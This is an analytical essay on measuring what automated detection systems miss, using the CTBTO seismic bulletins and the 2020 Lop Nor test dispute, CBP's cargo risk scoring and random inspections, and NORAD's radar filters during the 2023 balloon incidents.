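The 27% figure looks like the more reliable of the two 2023 figures that rely on ID numbers, because the slides give the count behind it. Analysts added 167,966 events in almost 13 years, or about 36 a day. The 2013 totals also support it. If analysts rejected 43% of that year's 54,327 SEL3 events, they kept about 31,000. Their own list for 2013 has 42,782 events, so they would have added roughly 12,000, or 28% of the list.

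The gap between 27% and 36% probably comes from events that analysts rebuilt. An event keeps its ID number even if an analyst moves it and replaces half its detections, so a comparison of ID numbers counts it as one the software found. A comparison of times, places and stations may fail to match the two versions and count the event as missed. Neither count is wrong, because the software drew attention to the right moment but reported a different event from the one that took place.

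Kitov states that about 60% of bulletin events start from SEL3, so about 40% do not. That is close to the 36% but more than twice the 17% from Ali and Alamneh, although both figures describe the final bulletin. Part of the difference may be that analysts can create new events without scanning for them, by splitting a merged SEL3 event in two or by noticing a leftover detection while correcting something else. The 17% is also lower than the 27%, possibly because Ali and Alamneh studied the seismic bulletins, while Wang and colleagues state that most added events are infrasound events. The figures can't be reconciled exactly because Kitov gives neither a period nor a breakdown.

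If the human-reviewed lists were complete, these figures would put the software's recall at 60% to 83% in recent years. Global Association has hardly changed since 2001, so the rise from 10% to 30% does not show that the software got worse. The network grew, and analysts seem to have searched harder, which increases the number of misses they find. *Trends in Waveform Data Processing and Analysis at the International Data Centre* (Pearce, 2015) found that the number of signals analysts detected by hand at primary arrays had increased substantially since 2005.

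The reviewed lists are far from complete. For the first two weeks of May 2010, an expert analyst compiled a more thorough list, which Tibi and colleagues call an Unconstrained Event Bulletin. It includes everything on the ordinary analysts' list and has 11,378 events, 9,802 of which were missing from the ordinary list. The software and the ordinary analysts together had therefore found 14% of the events in the expert's bulletin.

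The longer list was compiled without the centre's usual criteria, and many of the 9,802 events missing from the analysts' list were probably too small for three stations to record, so the analysts did not necessarily overlook events they should have reported. The number of earthquakes rises steeply as magnitude falls, so recall depends heavily on the smallest magnitude counted. Surprisingly, SEL3 included more of the 11,378 events than the analysts' list did. Analysts had apparently discarded some real events that the software had passed to them, as the contract reviewers did in the Redgrave comparison.

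### Weak events, and some strong ones

Most of the missed events are small. Ali and Alamneh found that the great majority of scanned events had magnitudes below 4.0, and in Wang and colleagues' data the magnitudes centre on 3.5. Nine in ten had signals from fewer than eight stations. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, and SEL3 contained it with 13 usable wave arrivals. The old software detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

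Strong events also go missing. Wang and colleagues traced one of magnitude 4.4, off the coast of central Chile. Magnitude is logarithmic, so its waves were about eight times larger than those of a typical missed event. Eight seismic stations detected it, and it appeared on the first automatic list but not on the second or third. The software had assigned the wrong phase at nearly every station. Because different phases travel at different speeds, a wrong label makes a good arrival time look inconsistent with the others. At one of the stations, in Bolivia, the software had correctly labelled only 7% of the arrivals of one phase common in that region. A lower detection threshold would not have helped, because the error came after detection.

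The software can also lose events through the way it requests auxiliary data. If an event is absent from the first two lists, the software does not request the matching recordings from the auxiliary stations, so an early miss makes later discovery less likely. In the first half of 2012, the centre made an exception and showed its analysts all the auxiliary data. Pearce reports a "dramatic increase" in signals detected by hand and concludes that the automatic requests were poorly tuned. Some of the extra signals may have come from the aftershocks of a huge earthquake off Sumatra that April, but the final bulletin lists only about 1,200 of these, compared with the roughly 20,000 events analysts normally list in half a year. Many of the extra signals would also have improved the location of an event already on the list rather than revealed a new one.

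The Sumatra aftershocks exposed a more serious weakness. When Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, re-examined the first 24 hours, they found five events missing from the final bulletin although all seven stations they used had recorded them. The largest had a magnitude of 4.95. They called this unacceptable for test monitoring and warned that a state could exploit it by setting off a test among the aftershocks of a great earthquake. The state would have to keep a device ready until such an earthquake occurred, but the analysts would then be at their busiest.

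### Searching the archive for known waveforms

Bobrov and colleagues found these events by waveform cross-correlation. Two events at nearly the same place send waves through the same rock, so their recordings at a given station have nearly the same shape, even if one is much weaker. The method takes the recording of a known event as a template and slides it along the archive, one sample at a time. At each position it calculates

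CC = Σ *vᵢwᵢ* / √(Σ *vᵢ*² × Σ *wᵢ*²),

where *v* is the template and *w* is the stretch of recording under it. The result is 1 when the shapes are identical, whatever their size, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over an array, the coefficient for ordinary noise is only a few hundredths, so a value of about 0.2 is usually enough to detect a signal. Kitov says that the method lowers the detection threshold by a factor of about ten.

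Cross-correlation has found many additional events. The most thorough trial covered the aftershocks of a small earthquake in the North Atlantic. The final bulletin had 38 events, and cross-correlation added 26 more that experienced analysts accepted. In a sequence in China, analysts had time to check 45 of 115 candidates and accepted 36.

Bobrov and colleagues conclude from this work that the bulletin "likely misses between 50% and 70% of events". That overstates their result. The 26 new events are 68% of the 38 already in the bulletin, but only 41% of the combined total of 64. Kitov, a co-author, later described the 50 to 70% as events found in addition to the bulletin, which would mean it misses between 33% and 41% of the total. Extrapolating from a few aftershock sequences to the whole world is also bold, because aftershocks cluster near one another, which suits a method that depends on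 close neighbours.

For the Sumatra sequence, the team used 16 aftershocks as templates and searched 44 days of recordings from seven arrays. The search produced about a million detections, which software combined into 4,924 candidate events, 2,763 of them absent from the bulletin. The centre's analysts were too busy to check all of the absent events, so the team gave them a random sample of about 10%, which it called an "exit poll". A sample of about 276 is enough to estimate the share of valid candidates to within about six percentage points. Because the sample was drawn only from the second program's output, it measures precision but not recall.

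Cross-correlation works only when the new event lies close to a template event, within several kilometres when the station is fairly near and within some tens of kilometres when it is far away. If a state tests somewhere with no recorded earthquakes or blasts, the method has no template to match.

Moore and Russell tried to remove this limitation with SIGVISA, a program that models the waveforms directly and so needs no separate detector. For a new event near past ones, it predicts the signal's detailed shape from the earlier signals. Elsewhere it uses a general curve that rises and decays like a typical seismic wave. It also allows some chance of an event anywhere on Earth. On data from the western United States, it found three times as many events as previous systems. On events with no earlier seismicity nearby, initial results were as good as those of existing systems or better. This second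 test matters more for nuclear monitoring, and its results did not show a threefold gain.

### Lop Nor, 22 June 2020

A dispute in February 2026 over one minute of stored data showed how much a new search of an archive can establish. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had violated the treaty, which both countries have signed but neither has ratified. DiNanno also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes of TNT, and alleged that it hid its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States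 would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

Robert Floyd replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. He added that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

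China denied the accusation. According to its foreign ministry, Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, said on 11 February that Floyd's statement fully proved the accusation false. The statement could not prove that, because it gave a detection limit of 500 tonnes and the accusation concerned smaller tests with muffled signals. In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

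On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, added a time of 09:18 UTC and a magnitude of about 2.75. Daily Sabah reported that the signal came from PS23, a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan. PS23 is the array at Makanchi, one of the three primary stations that Ali and Alamneh say contribute most to events found by scanning.

Floyd then issued a second statement, which the CTBTO published that day. The network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart and, according to the published coordinates, about 60 kilometres from each other. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not show what had caused them.

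The two statements are consistent, since a network can record a signal without providing enough data to determine whether it fits a nuclear test. But anyone who had read only the first, as Li had when he gave his interview, could easily have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing. The two events were not in the final bulletin either. According to Kitov, it lists only one event between 21 and 23 June in a region that includes both sets of coordinates. That event, at 10:38 UTC, had a magnitude of 3.87. It is almost certainly the magnitude 4.1 earthquake, about 200 kilometres from the test site, that CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* judged unlikely to be connected with activity there.

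Seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, independently found a signal from the Lop Nor region at 09:18. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so it produces mostly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces strong shear waves as well. But NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR that the signal was weak and came from a single station (Connecticut Public, 2026). Natural earthquakes can give the same ratio when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said in a press release on 19 February that it could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

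On 23 February, Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the network registers extremely small events, but that today's technology cannot always determine their origin (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

#### Thirty candidates in three days

Kitov, who had worked on the cross-correlation studies at the data centre, ran the method over the stored recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020. The search used 76 template events and covered an area of about seven degrees by nine in western China. It produced 30 candidate events, 12 on each of the first two days and six on the third, while the final bulletin had only one event. One of the 30 matched the bulletin event, although the search placed it some distance away.

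No analyst had reviewed the candidates, so some may be chance combinations of noise. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) applies the same method near Russia's Pacific coast, where the number of candidates depended strongly on the settings. On five days for which the final bulletin had no events in the area, the method produced an average of 28 candidates a day with strict settings and 198 with weak ones.

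The timing suggests that many of the 30 were real. Twenty fell between 06:00 and 15:00, but an even spread over the day would put about 11 in those nine hours. Kitov attributes most of them to mining and other industry. If the times are in UTC, as the bulletin's are, those hours are noon to 9 p.m. in Xinjiang's local time, which only loosely matches a working day.

Kitov worked from a date in the news without knowing the hour, and does not say whether any candidate occurred at 09:18. A match would have been informative, because with 30 candidates in three days, the chance that one falls in any given minute by coincidence is below 1%. The lack of a match would have meant much less, because none of the 76 templates can be the recording of an announced nuclear explosion at Lop Nor. The templates came from the centre's own bulletin, whose events in this region date from 2003 onwards, and China's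 last announced test was in 1996. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, which says the network might detect explosions of a few tonnes or less if it had templates from known test sites, an advantage Kitov's search did not have.

#### Why the archive could not settle the cause

The new searches were possible because the data centre keeps its waveforms, including those in which its software found no event. Once the United States had specified the minute to check, anyone with access could examine it with methods too slow or too prone to false alarms for daily worldwide monitoring. This is the strongest argument for keeping raw data. If the centre had followed a retention rule like the Marine Corps one for drone video, there would have been nothing left to examine almost six years later.

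But a new search can use only what the sensors recorded at the time. If only one station picked up a clear signal in 2020, later software cannot supply a recording from a second station, and a single station gives only a rough location. The size of the signal also leaves its source uncertain. Liang reports estimates from a 2012 study by the US National Academies that decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity, could reduce the apparent yield of a test by a factor of 70 in salt and by 20 to 40 in rock. Tests at Lop Nor took place in granite and other rock. A signal that looks like ten tonnes of TNT could therefore come from a ten-tonne blast in a mine, a decoupled nuclear test of 200 to 400 tonnes, or a small earthquake.

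Settling the matter would take other evidence. The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections, which Floyd described as tools for resolving doubts below the network's detection limit, but states cannot formally use them until the treaty is in force. An inspection now would also be too late to detect the short-lived radioactive gases that are among the clearest signs of a nuclear explosion.

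On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off an underground chemical explosion to help detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegation against China. The shape of a seismic wave depends on the rock it crosses, so a recording made elsewhere cannot serve as a template for Lop Nor. However, the recording can show how much a tunnel muffles an explosion of known size and how it changes the balance of compressional and shear waves. Testers could also add scaled-down copies of the recording to live data to see whether the software finds them.

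## Cargo screening: random inspections as a test of a risk score

The analysts in Vienna look for missed events where they expect to find them, so their counts do not give a miss rate for the whole archive. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is better able to calculate one, because its software gives a risk score to every cargo shipment that arrives by sea and a separate programme picks some shipments for inspection at random.

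The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Supply Chain Security* (2012) that the score had rated as high risk only 6.3% of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat.

The Automated Targeting System scores containers using shipping data rather than a sensor feed, but it poses the same audit problem as software that triages drone video. About 13.4 million containers reached US seaports in fiscal year 2011, far more than officers could open. The software helps decide which ones they inspect, and nobody learns what was in the others.

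### How a shipment gets its score

A carrier must send CBP the ship's manifest, a list of its cargo, 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Importers add ten items, such as the country of origin, and carriers add two, including a plan of where each container sits on the ship. The software combines these into one record per shipment, which is one lot of cargo from one sender to one recipient. A shipment can fill several containers or share one with others.

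A set of rules then checks the record. One rule might look for a company name that matches a known terrorist's, and another for a missing address. If a rule finds its risk factor, the software adds that rule's weight to the shipment's score. CBP sorts the totals into low, medium and high risk.

The real weights are not public, but suppose a name match is worth 60 points, a missing address is worth 15, and high risk starts at 70. A shipment with both problems scores 75 and is high risk. A smuggler who fills in every field and ships through a company with a clean record scores zero, whatever is in the container.

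Officers must review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They must hold high-risk shipments for examination unless further research explains the score, for example by showing that a name only resembles one on a watch list. They may examine medium-risk and low-risk shipments at their discretion. An examination usually starts with an X-ray or gamma-ray image, and officers open the container if the image shows something odd.

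Few shipments reach the high-risk level. *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (CBP's parent department), counted 362,179 high-risk shipments among nearly 21 million over 18 months, or 1.7%. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) reports that less than 1% of about 11.6 million shipments a year were high-risk in fiscal years 2009 to 2013. Officers examined more than 90% of those high-risk shipments.

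Shipments scored as low-risk get more attention than the rejected data in the drone case. At five of the six port offices that GAO visited for its 2012 report, officers ran searches to make sure that someone had reviewed the data on every shipment, including low-risk ones. About 99% of containers also pass a radiation detector before leaving the port. But reviewers mostly read the same documents that the software scored. CBP took X-ray or gamma-ray images of only 4.13% of containers in fiscal 2011, and almost 13 million were not imaged.

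### The random sample

CBP's Compliance Measurement Program has picked shipments at random since 1995, originally to measure how well importers obeyed trade law. The *Compliance Measurement (CM) Program Overview* (2008) describes a stratified sample, in which CBP sorts shipments into groups by security risk, past compliance and other factors, draws at random within each group, and weights the results. If CBP inspects one in 100 shipments from a risky group and one in 1,000 from a safe group, each violation found in the risky group counts 100 times and each one found in the safe group counts 1,000 times. The weighted total estimates violations among all imports, even though the risky group is over-represented in the sample.

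GAO recommended in 2004 that CBP run random inspections that officers could not waive, to compare the results with those of the score. In 2006 Congress also required random container searches in addition to targeted ones, in a provision now in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code. GAO later reviewed the programme's sampling method and found it statistically valid.

CBP had a valid sample but could not use it to test the score. The agency planned to examine 30,000 random shipments in fiscal 2006, but GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* (2006) found that it had no system to combine the results with those of its targeted inspections, so it could not compare them. In March 2008 CBP added a module to the targeting system to record examination results.

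Ports also have their own rules, such as scanning every seventh container unloaded from a ship. This works much like a random sample as long as the unloading order is unrelated to the contents. A smuggler who knew the rule and could influence the order could avoid the scan.

### The 2012 result in counts

For summer 2011 to spring 2012, CBP calculated a recall, which it calls the true positive rate, of 6.3%. The score had therefore rated 93.7% of shipments with a threat as medium or low risk. The false positive rate, the share of examined shipments without a threat that the score had rated high risk, was 3.6%.

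The summary of GAO's report describes the measures differently, as the percentages of high-risk shipments that do and do not contain a threat. Those percentages would add up to 100, but the reported figures are 6.3 and 3.6, so the definitions in the body of the report must be correct.

GAO does not give the number of threats that officers found. The table assumes that they found 100 in 10,000 examined shipments.

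| | Threat found | No threat found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 6 | 356 | 362 |
| Rated medium or low risk | 94 | 9,544 | 9,638 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A score with no information would label threats and harmless shipments high risk at equal rates. If CBP ignored the documents and labeled 3.6% of shipments high risk at random, it would label about 3.6% of the threats and 3.6% of the harmless shipments. It would therefore catch about four of the 100 threats, while the real score caught six. In the table, shipments rated medium or low were hardly safer than the whole group, since 0.98% of them held a threat, compared with 1% of all examined shipments.

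With only 100 threats, this small advantage could be luck, since random selection would catch six or more about 15% of the time. With 1,000 threats, a gap between 6.3% and 3.6% would almost never arise by chance.

### Proxy threats

No examination had ever found a weapon of mass destruction in a container, so CBP had no real cases on which to test the score. A consulting firm it hired in 2005 defined proxy threats to use instead. These were shipments with signs of materials or behaviour that the firm believed were similar "in physical attributes, magnitude, and intent" to those of a terrorist shipment. GAO noted that nobody could validate the choice of proxies without a real case.

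The definition affects what the 6.3% means. If many of the proxies were, say, drugs behind a false wall, CBP was testing whether a score designed to find terrorists also finds drug smugglers. A low result could mean that the score is poor, or that drug smugglers' paperwork doesn't look like terrorists' paperwork. Even if recall on these proxies had been 95%, it would have been just as hard to infer how well the score would find a nuclear device. CBP officials acknowledged the problem, and by 2012 the agency had working groups revising its definitions of a threat and of "national security".

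The random sample has no real cases either, but it can put an upper limit on how common they are. If officers inspect 30,000 random shipments and find no weapon, the rule of three puts the rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Among 11.6 million shipments a year, that still allows up to 1,160 weapons. Nobody believes there are that many, but the reasons come from intelligence and general knowledge rather than the inspections.

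### Who chose the examined shipments

Both rates cover only examined shipments, and CBP did not choose most of those at random. Officers examined nearly all the high-risk shipments but only a small share of the rest, so the rates may be affected by verification bias. The correction that Cronin and Vickers applied to biopsies gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

If officers examined 90% of high-risk shipments and 4.13% of all shipments (assuming GAO's figure for containers also holds for shipments), the 10,000 examined shipments in the table would come from about 242,000 arrivals. About 400 of those arrivals would have a high-risk rating, and those 400 would include seven threats.

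The estimated number of threats among the medium-risk and low-risk arrivals depends on how well officers chose which of them to examine. If they did no better than chance, threats were as common in the unexamined shipments as in the examined ones, so these arrivals held about 2,350 threats and recall would be 0.3%. If the officers found every threat, these arrivals held only the 94 in the table, and recall would be about 7%.

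The false positive rate also changes, to about 0.17% of harmless arrivals in both cases, because officers examined so few of the arrivals not rated high risk. The score would therefore be about 1.8 times as likely to flag a threat as a harmless shipment if officers chose at random, and about 40 times as likely if they found every threat. GAO's two rates support the claim that a high-risk rating alone missed more than nine in ten proxy threats, since recall is at most about 7% across this range, but they do not show that the score was nearly useless.

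The 93.7% includes only threats that officers found. Something other than a high-risk rating led them to those shipments, such as their own research, a search for drugs, a medium-risk rating or random selection. Officers at one port told GAO that further automation might reduce the use of their knowledge of local trade. The figures give some support to their concern, but GAO does not break down the finds by what prompted each examination.

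Using only the random inspections would remove most of the bias but make the estimate less precise. If one shipment in 1,000 held a proxy threat, a simple random sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 such shipments. With a recall of 6.3%, the score would flag about two of them, and two out of 30 is compatible with a true recall of 1% to 22%. Pooling five years would narrow the range to roughly 3% to 11%, but only if the rules stayed the same, and CBP made 22 rule changes in 2007 alone.

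### Had the score got worse?

The previous version of the rules had a recall of about 20% from late fiscal 2009 through fiscal 2010. The new version took effect in early 2011 and its recall was generally below 10%, so the update appeared to have cut recall by more than half.

GAO warns against that comparison because CBP changed its calculation method between the two assessments, and nobody could tell how much of the fall came from the change. A stricter threshold would also lower recall, even if the new rules ranked shipments just as well. Comparing both sets of rules on the same past shipments could have settled the question.

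CBP had not done that before choosing the new version. It designed five alternatives and seriously considered two. For these two, it estimated how many shipments each would rate high risk, and so how much work each would create at the ports. It could not show GAO any evidence that the version it chose found more threats than the other one or than the old rules. Workload is much easier to estimate than misses, because it requires only a count of high scores, while estimating misses requires examination results.

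By May 2007, CBP had also tested the score by running about 26,000 mock shipments through the software. Unlike covert tests at checkpoints and borders, this was a computer exercise that used no real objects. GAO's public account gives the number of mock shipments but not the share that the score rated high risk.

### Measures without targets

CBP had been able to measure recall since April 2006, when the consulting firm delivered its method. CBP told GAO that year it would set targets, but six years later it had set none. GAO therefore concluded that it was "not clear" whether a recall of 6.3% was low enough to call for changes.

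That sounds odd when the score had missed 93.7% of the threats, but a sensible target does depend on workload. In the example above, if officers had chosen at random, the arrivals held about 2,350 threats, and only 400 shipments were rated high-risk. Even if all 400 had held threats, recall would have been only about 17%. CBP would have needed to decide how many examinations it could carry out and what recall to expect from them.

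CBP also took the measurements late. Its plan called for quarterly assessments, but it did the first one in the summer of 2012, 18 months after the new rules took effect, and then divided the results into quarters. By then it had already decided to hold a conference on updating the rules, so the miss rate did not prompt that decision. Officials told GAO that they had not consistently had the staff for assessments since the consulting contract ended in July 2011.

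Homeland Security accepted GAO's two recommendations, to set targets and to show that new rules work better than old ones. In the reply that GAO printed with its report, the department promised to act on both by September 2013 but said it would still update the rules in response to current threats and intelligence. That is reasonable, since officials need to act on a tip about a particular company before the next quarterly statistics are available.

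CBP made the changes in May 2015. Its revised procedure sets a performance target and requires a review of the rules if the score misses the target for two quarters in a row. Managers must also compare any new version with the existing one. GAO closed both recommendations as implemented, but its public summary gives neither the target nor a later recall figure, so an outsider cannot tell whether the score improved.

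### Records of examinations

An audit of the score also depends on accurate records of what officers examined. For the 2010 report, the inspector general randomly sampled 391 high-risk shipments from seven ports. CBP could not document an examination or a waiver for 57 of them. Of those 57, 48 dated from before CBP tightened its policy in May 2007.

CBP policy at the time required officers to keep scanner images for only 30 days, unless an examination led to a seizure or a similar event. The department kept the risk assessments for up to 15 years. CBP could therefore test new rules on old shipping data, but it could not run better image software over last year's scans.

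Five years later, GAO still found errors in the records. It checked 40 high-risk shipments that CBP's data listed as waived and found that officers had actually waived 28. Of another 40 listed as neither examined nor waived, only two belonged in that category. Many of the others were not high risk when they arrived or had never reached the United States.

CBP's own inspections were too small to find many such errors. Each port checked between ten and 20 shipments per question, whether it handled thousands of shipments or millions. If officers had mishandled 5% of shipments, a sample of 20 would contain no errors 36% of the time. CBP also counted faulty worksheets instead of faulty shipments, so a port with one error counted the same as a port with 20. On this basis it calculated a compliance rate above 93% and cut the inspections from every year to every other year. The questions covered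 only whether officers had held, examined and recorded shipments correctly, so the results could not show how many threats the score had rated low.

### Undefined measures for scanners

CBP set three key performance measures for its large scanners in 2015. One requires the machines to be available 95% of the time. The others require officers to inspect 100% of "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, and 100% of "targeted" containers, cargo and mail. In *Border Security*, testimony to a House subcommittee based on a September 2025 GAO report, Benedict (2026) explains that CBP had never clearly defined the last two measures. Officials didn't know how the agency had meant to measure them, so they reported no results.

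CBP has agreed to define the measures. But both cover only items that somebody has already singled out, so even a perfect result would not show how many items were missed.

The scanners could provide a better test. Until 2020, CBP used them at land crossings mainly on vehicles that an officer had referred for a closer look. It has since installed many ahead of the inspection booth, where they scan every vehicle in the lane before an officer speaks to the driver. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the share of commercial vehicles scanned rose from 16% to 27%, and the share of passenger vehicles rose from 2% to 8%. Most rail crossings already had a similar system; DHS OIG (2015) describes inbound trains passing through a gamma-ray scanner.

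Where a scanner scans every vehicle in a lane, CBP can compare what it finds in suspicious vehicles with what it finds in vehicles that officers would have waved through. The sample is imperfect because drivers can choose a lane without a scanner, and smugglers have the most reason to do so. Crossings also lacked the staff to use the machines fully, because officers have to review the images.

### Trusted firms and fewer inspections

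Shipping companies can reduce their chance of inspection by joining the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism and meeting its security requirements. Proof of membership can lower a shipment's score below the high-risk threshold. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the programme had almost 11,000 members in August 2025 and members accounted for over 51% of US imports by value in fiscal 2023.

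Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, such as drug smuggling. That was only about 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, though members bring in half the country's imports. But officers inspect members' cargo less often, so they have fewer chances to find anything in it. The data also leave out some incidents, including ones that members reported themselves.

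Lighter inspection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Non-members had about 100 times as many incidents per dollar of imports, so if members were equally risky, CBP would have had to detect their incidents at about a hundredth of the rate for non-members. But members may ship more valuable goods, in which case the gap per shipment would be smaller. Random inspections of members and non-members, at known rates, would give a fairer comparison.

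CBP took no action against one firm with trusted status after an incident in 2021. The firm was then involved in dozens more incidents before CBP suspended it two years later. GAO found that CBP did not consistently investigate such incidents or explain why it had left a firm's status unchanged.

By May 2026 CBP had adopted criteria for suspending members and planned a quarterly audit of a random sample of incident records. GAO has closed all six of its recommendations. The new audit should make the records more reliable, but it samples incidents CBP already knows about, not members' shipments that officers let through without inspection.

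## The 2023 balloons: reopening a radar filter after an incident

CBP at least had a random sample to test its score against. North American air defence changed one of its filters in February 2023 because a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States in view of people on the ground. In the eight days after a fighter destroyed that balloon, US pilots shot down three more objects, all of them probably harmless.

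The filter belongs to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly to watch the continent's airspace.

### How a velocity gate works

Radar picks up birds, rain and cars on nearby roads as well as aircraft. With a velocity gate, the software estimates each object's speed and removes anything below a set minimum from the operator's screen. NORAD also filters by size and altitude, according to FlightGlobal.

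Suppose the gate is 70 knots and the radar sweeps every 12 seconds. An airliner flying at 450 knots moves 2.8 kilometres between sweeps and stays on the screen. A balloon drifting at 30 knots moves 185 metres, so the software removes it, as it does geese, however strong its echo. Unlike a drone-video model, which may catch one truck and miss the next, a speed gate removes every slow object, even one as large as the Chinese balloon, which was about 200 feet tall.

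A balloon travels at the speed of the wind, so the same balloon could pass the gate one day and fail it the next. The Chinese balloon took about four days to travel some 3,500 kilometres from northern Idaho to the coast of South Carolina. It averaged about 20 knots in a straight line, though its actual path was longer. *NORAD's Surveillance Capabilities and Responsiveness Are Sound* (Venable, 2024) gives 25 knots as the slowest speed that the radars covering the lower 48 states can detect, a figure from a 1986 specification. Those radars might have lost the balloon at times even without a gate.

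### From one balloon to four shoot-downs

NORAD's first warning of the balloon came from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, which reported it north of the Aleutian Islands on 27 January 2023, according to *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025). NORAD's radars in Alaska detected it the next day. It drifted over Alaska and western Canada and re-entered the United States on 31 January. That same day, an Air Canada crew reported a large balloon above them with something hanging from it.

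A fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. Two days later General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, admitted that earlier Chinese balloons had reached North America and that "we did not detect those threats" (Breaking Defense). Officials counted four of them, three during Donald Trump's first presidency and one early in Joe Biden's.

NORAD then adjusted its radars to look for small, slow objects at high altitude. White House spokesman John Kirby said it had changed "the filters and the gains" (briefing transcript, CNN 2023). Gain is amplification, so NORAD was apparently letting through fainter echoes as well as slower ones. Three more shoot-downs followed on consecutive days. The table's details are from Glesby and Lackenbauer.

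| Date | Place | Altitude in feet | What it was | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Off South Carolina | About 58,000 | Chinese surveillance balloon | 1 |
| 10 February | Off northern Alaska | 40,000 | Unknown; searchers found no debris | 1 |
| 11 February | Central Yukon | About 40,000 | Possibly a hobby balloon; searchers found no debris | 1 |
| 12 February | Lake Huron | About 20,000 | Probably weather equipment | 2 |

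### How the earlier flights came to light

On 6 February VanHerck said the intelligence agencies had identified the four earlier balloons afterwards "through additional means of collection". The officials did not say that NORAD had found them by replaying old radar recordings.

VanHerck's wording at a briefing on 12 February was more ambiguous. *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (Erickson, 2023) reproduces the Pentagon's transcript. VanHerck said of the earlier balloons that "we went back and we were able to reconstruct them", but did not specify the data. Dalton, who briefed reporters with him, described intelligence that officials had come to understand largely in retrospect. Stored radar data may have helped to reconstruct the routes, but neither official said that it led to the discovery of the earlier balloons.

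Old reports of unidentified objects are another possible source. Sean Kirkpatrick, director of the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates such reports, discussed them at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Mission, Activities, Oversight, and Budget* (2023). About 150 of the roughly 366 cases in a report that January were probably balloons or something similar, though Kirkpatrick stressed that this did not mean the office had resolved them. Neither VanHerck nor Dalton linked the four Chinese flights to such reports.

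The total of four therefore includes only the balloons that intelligence agencies happened to find. The locations are also uncertain, because Glesby and Lackenbauer write of four balloons but name five sightings: two near Florida and one each near Texas, Hawaii and Guam.

Stored radar data did solve an earlier case. On 15 April 2015 Doug Hughes flew a gyrocopter, a tiny open aircraft with a rotor, from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, to the lawn of the US Capitol. Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described the search for its radar track in testimony to Congress (Huerta, in *Before the House Government Oversight and Reform Committee*). Filters keep most objects without transponders off controllers' screens. An analyst who knew where and roughly when Hughes had taken off searched the unfiltered data and found a slow dot moving from Gettysburg towards the Capitol.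 It disappeared at about the time he landed. The dot had appeared only intermittently, and during the flight nothing had distinguished it from the non-aircraft tracks.

NORAD later ran the data from that day through Pathfinder, software that combines feeds from many sensors. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* quotes VanHerck as saying that Pathfinder "easily detected" the gyrocopter. The testers already knew what was there, as they did in the replay of the shepherd video at Maven. The result would mean much more with a count of the birds and cars that Pathfinder flagged that afternoon.

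The analyst's search worked because Hughes's route and departure time narrowed it down, just as a specified minute narrowed the search of the seismic archive for June 2020. VanHerck told reporters that NORAD would also search its data for earlier objects like the three small ones. That search is harder because nobody knew when or where to look. Glesby and Lackenbauer, writing almost three years later, mention no result from it.

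### Was the filter to blame?

The administration had briefed Congress on China's balloons in August 2022, and a reporter asked on 12 February why NORAD had not changed the gates then. VanHerck replied that NORAD had not seen a need. Dalton added that the briefings had gone through intelligence channels, and that the 2023 balloon differed because it had crossed the whole continental United States. So the government had known about missed balloons for at least five months without changing the filter that may have hidden them, and it changed the filter only after a balloon was visible to the public.

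Venable, a former fighter pilot at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thinks the radar filter was not the problem. In Venable's account, US agencies tracked the 2023 balloon from its launch in China and warned NORAD a day before it came within radar range. The radars then found the balloon and fighters intercepted it. VanHerck notified the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 27 January, but the defence secretary did not ask for military options until 1 February. Venable concludes that the sensors worked, and that the president and the defence secretary failed to act while the balloon was over empty country.

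That is a reasonable interpretation of the fifth balloon, but it does not explain why NORAD missed the other four. VanHerck had reason to defend his radars, yet he called those misses a gap in NORAD's awareness.

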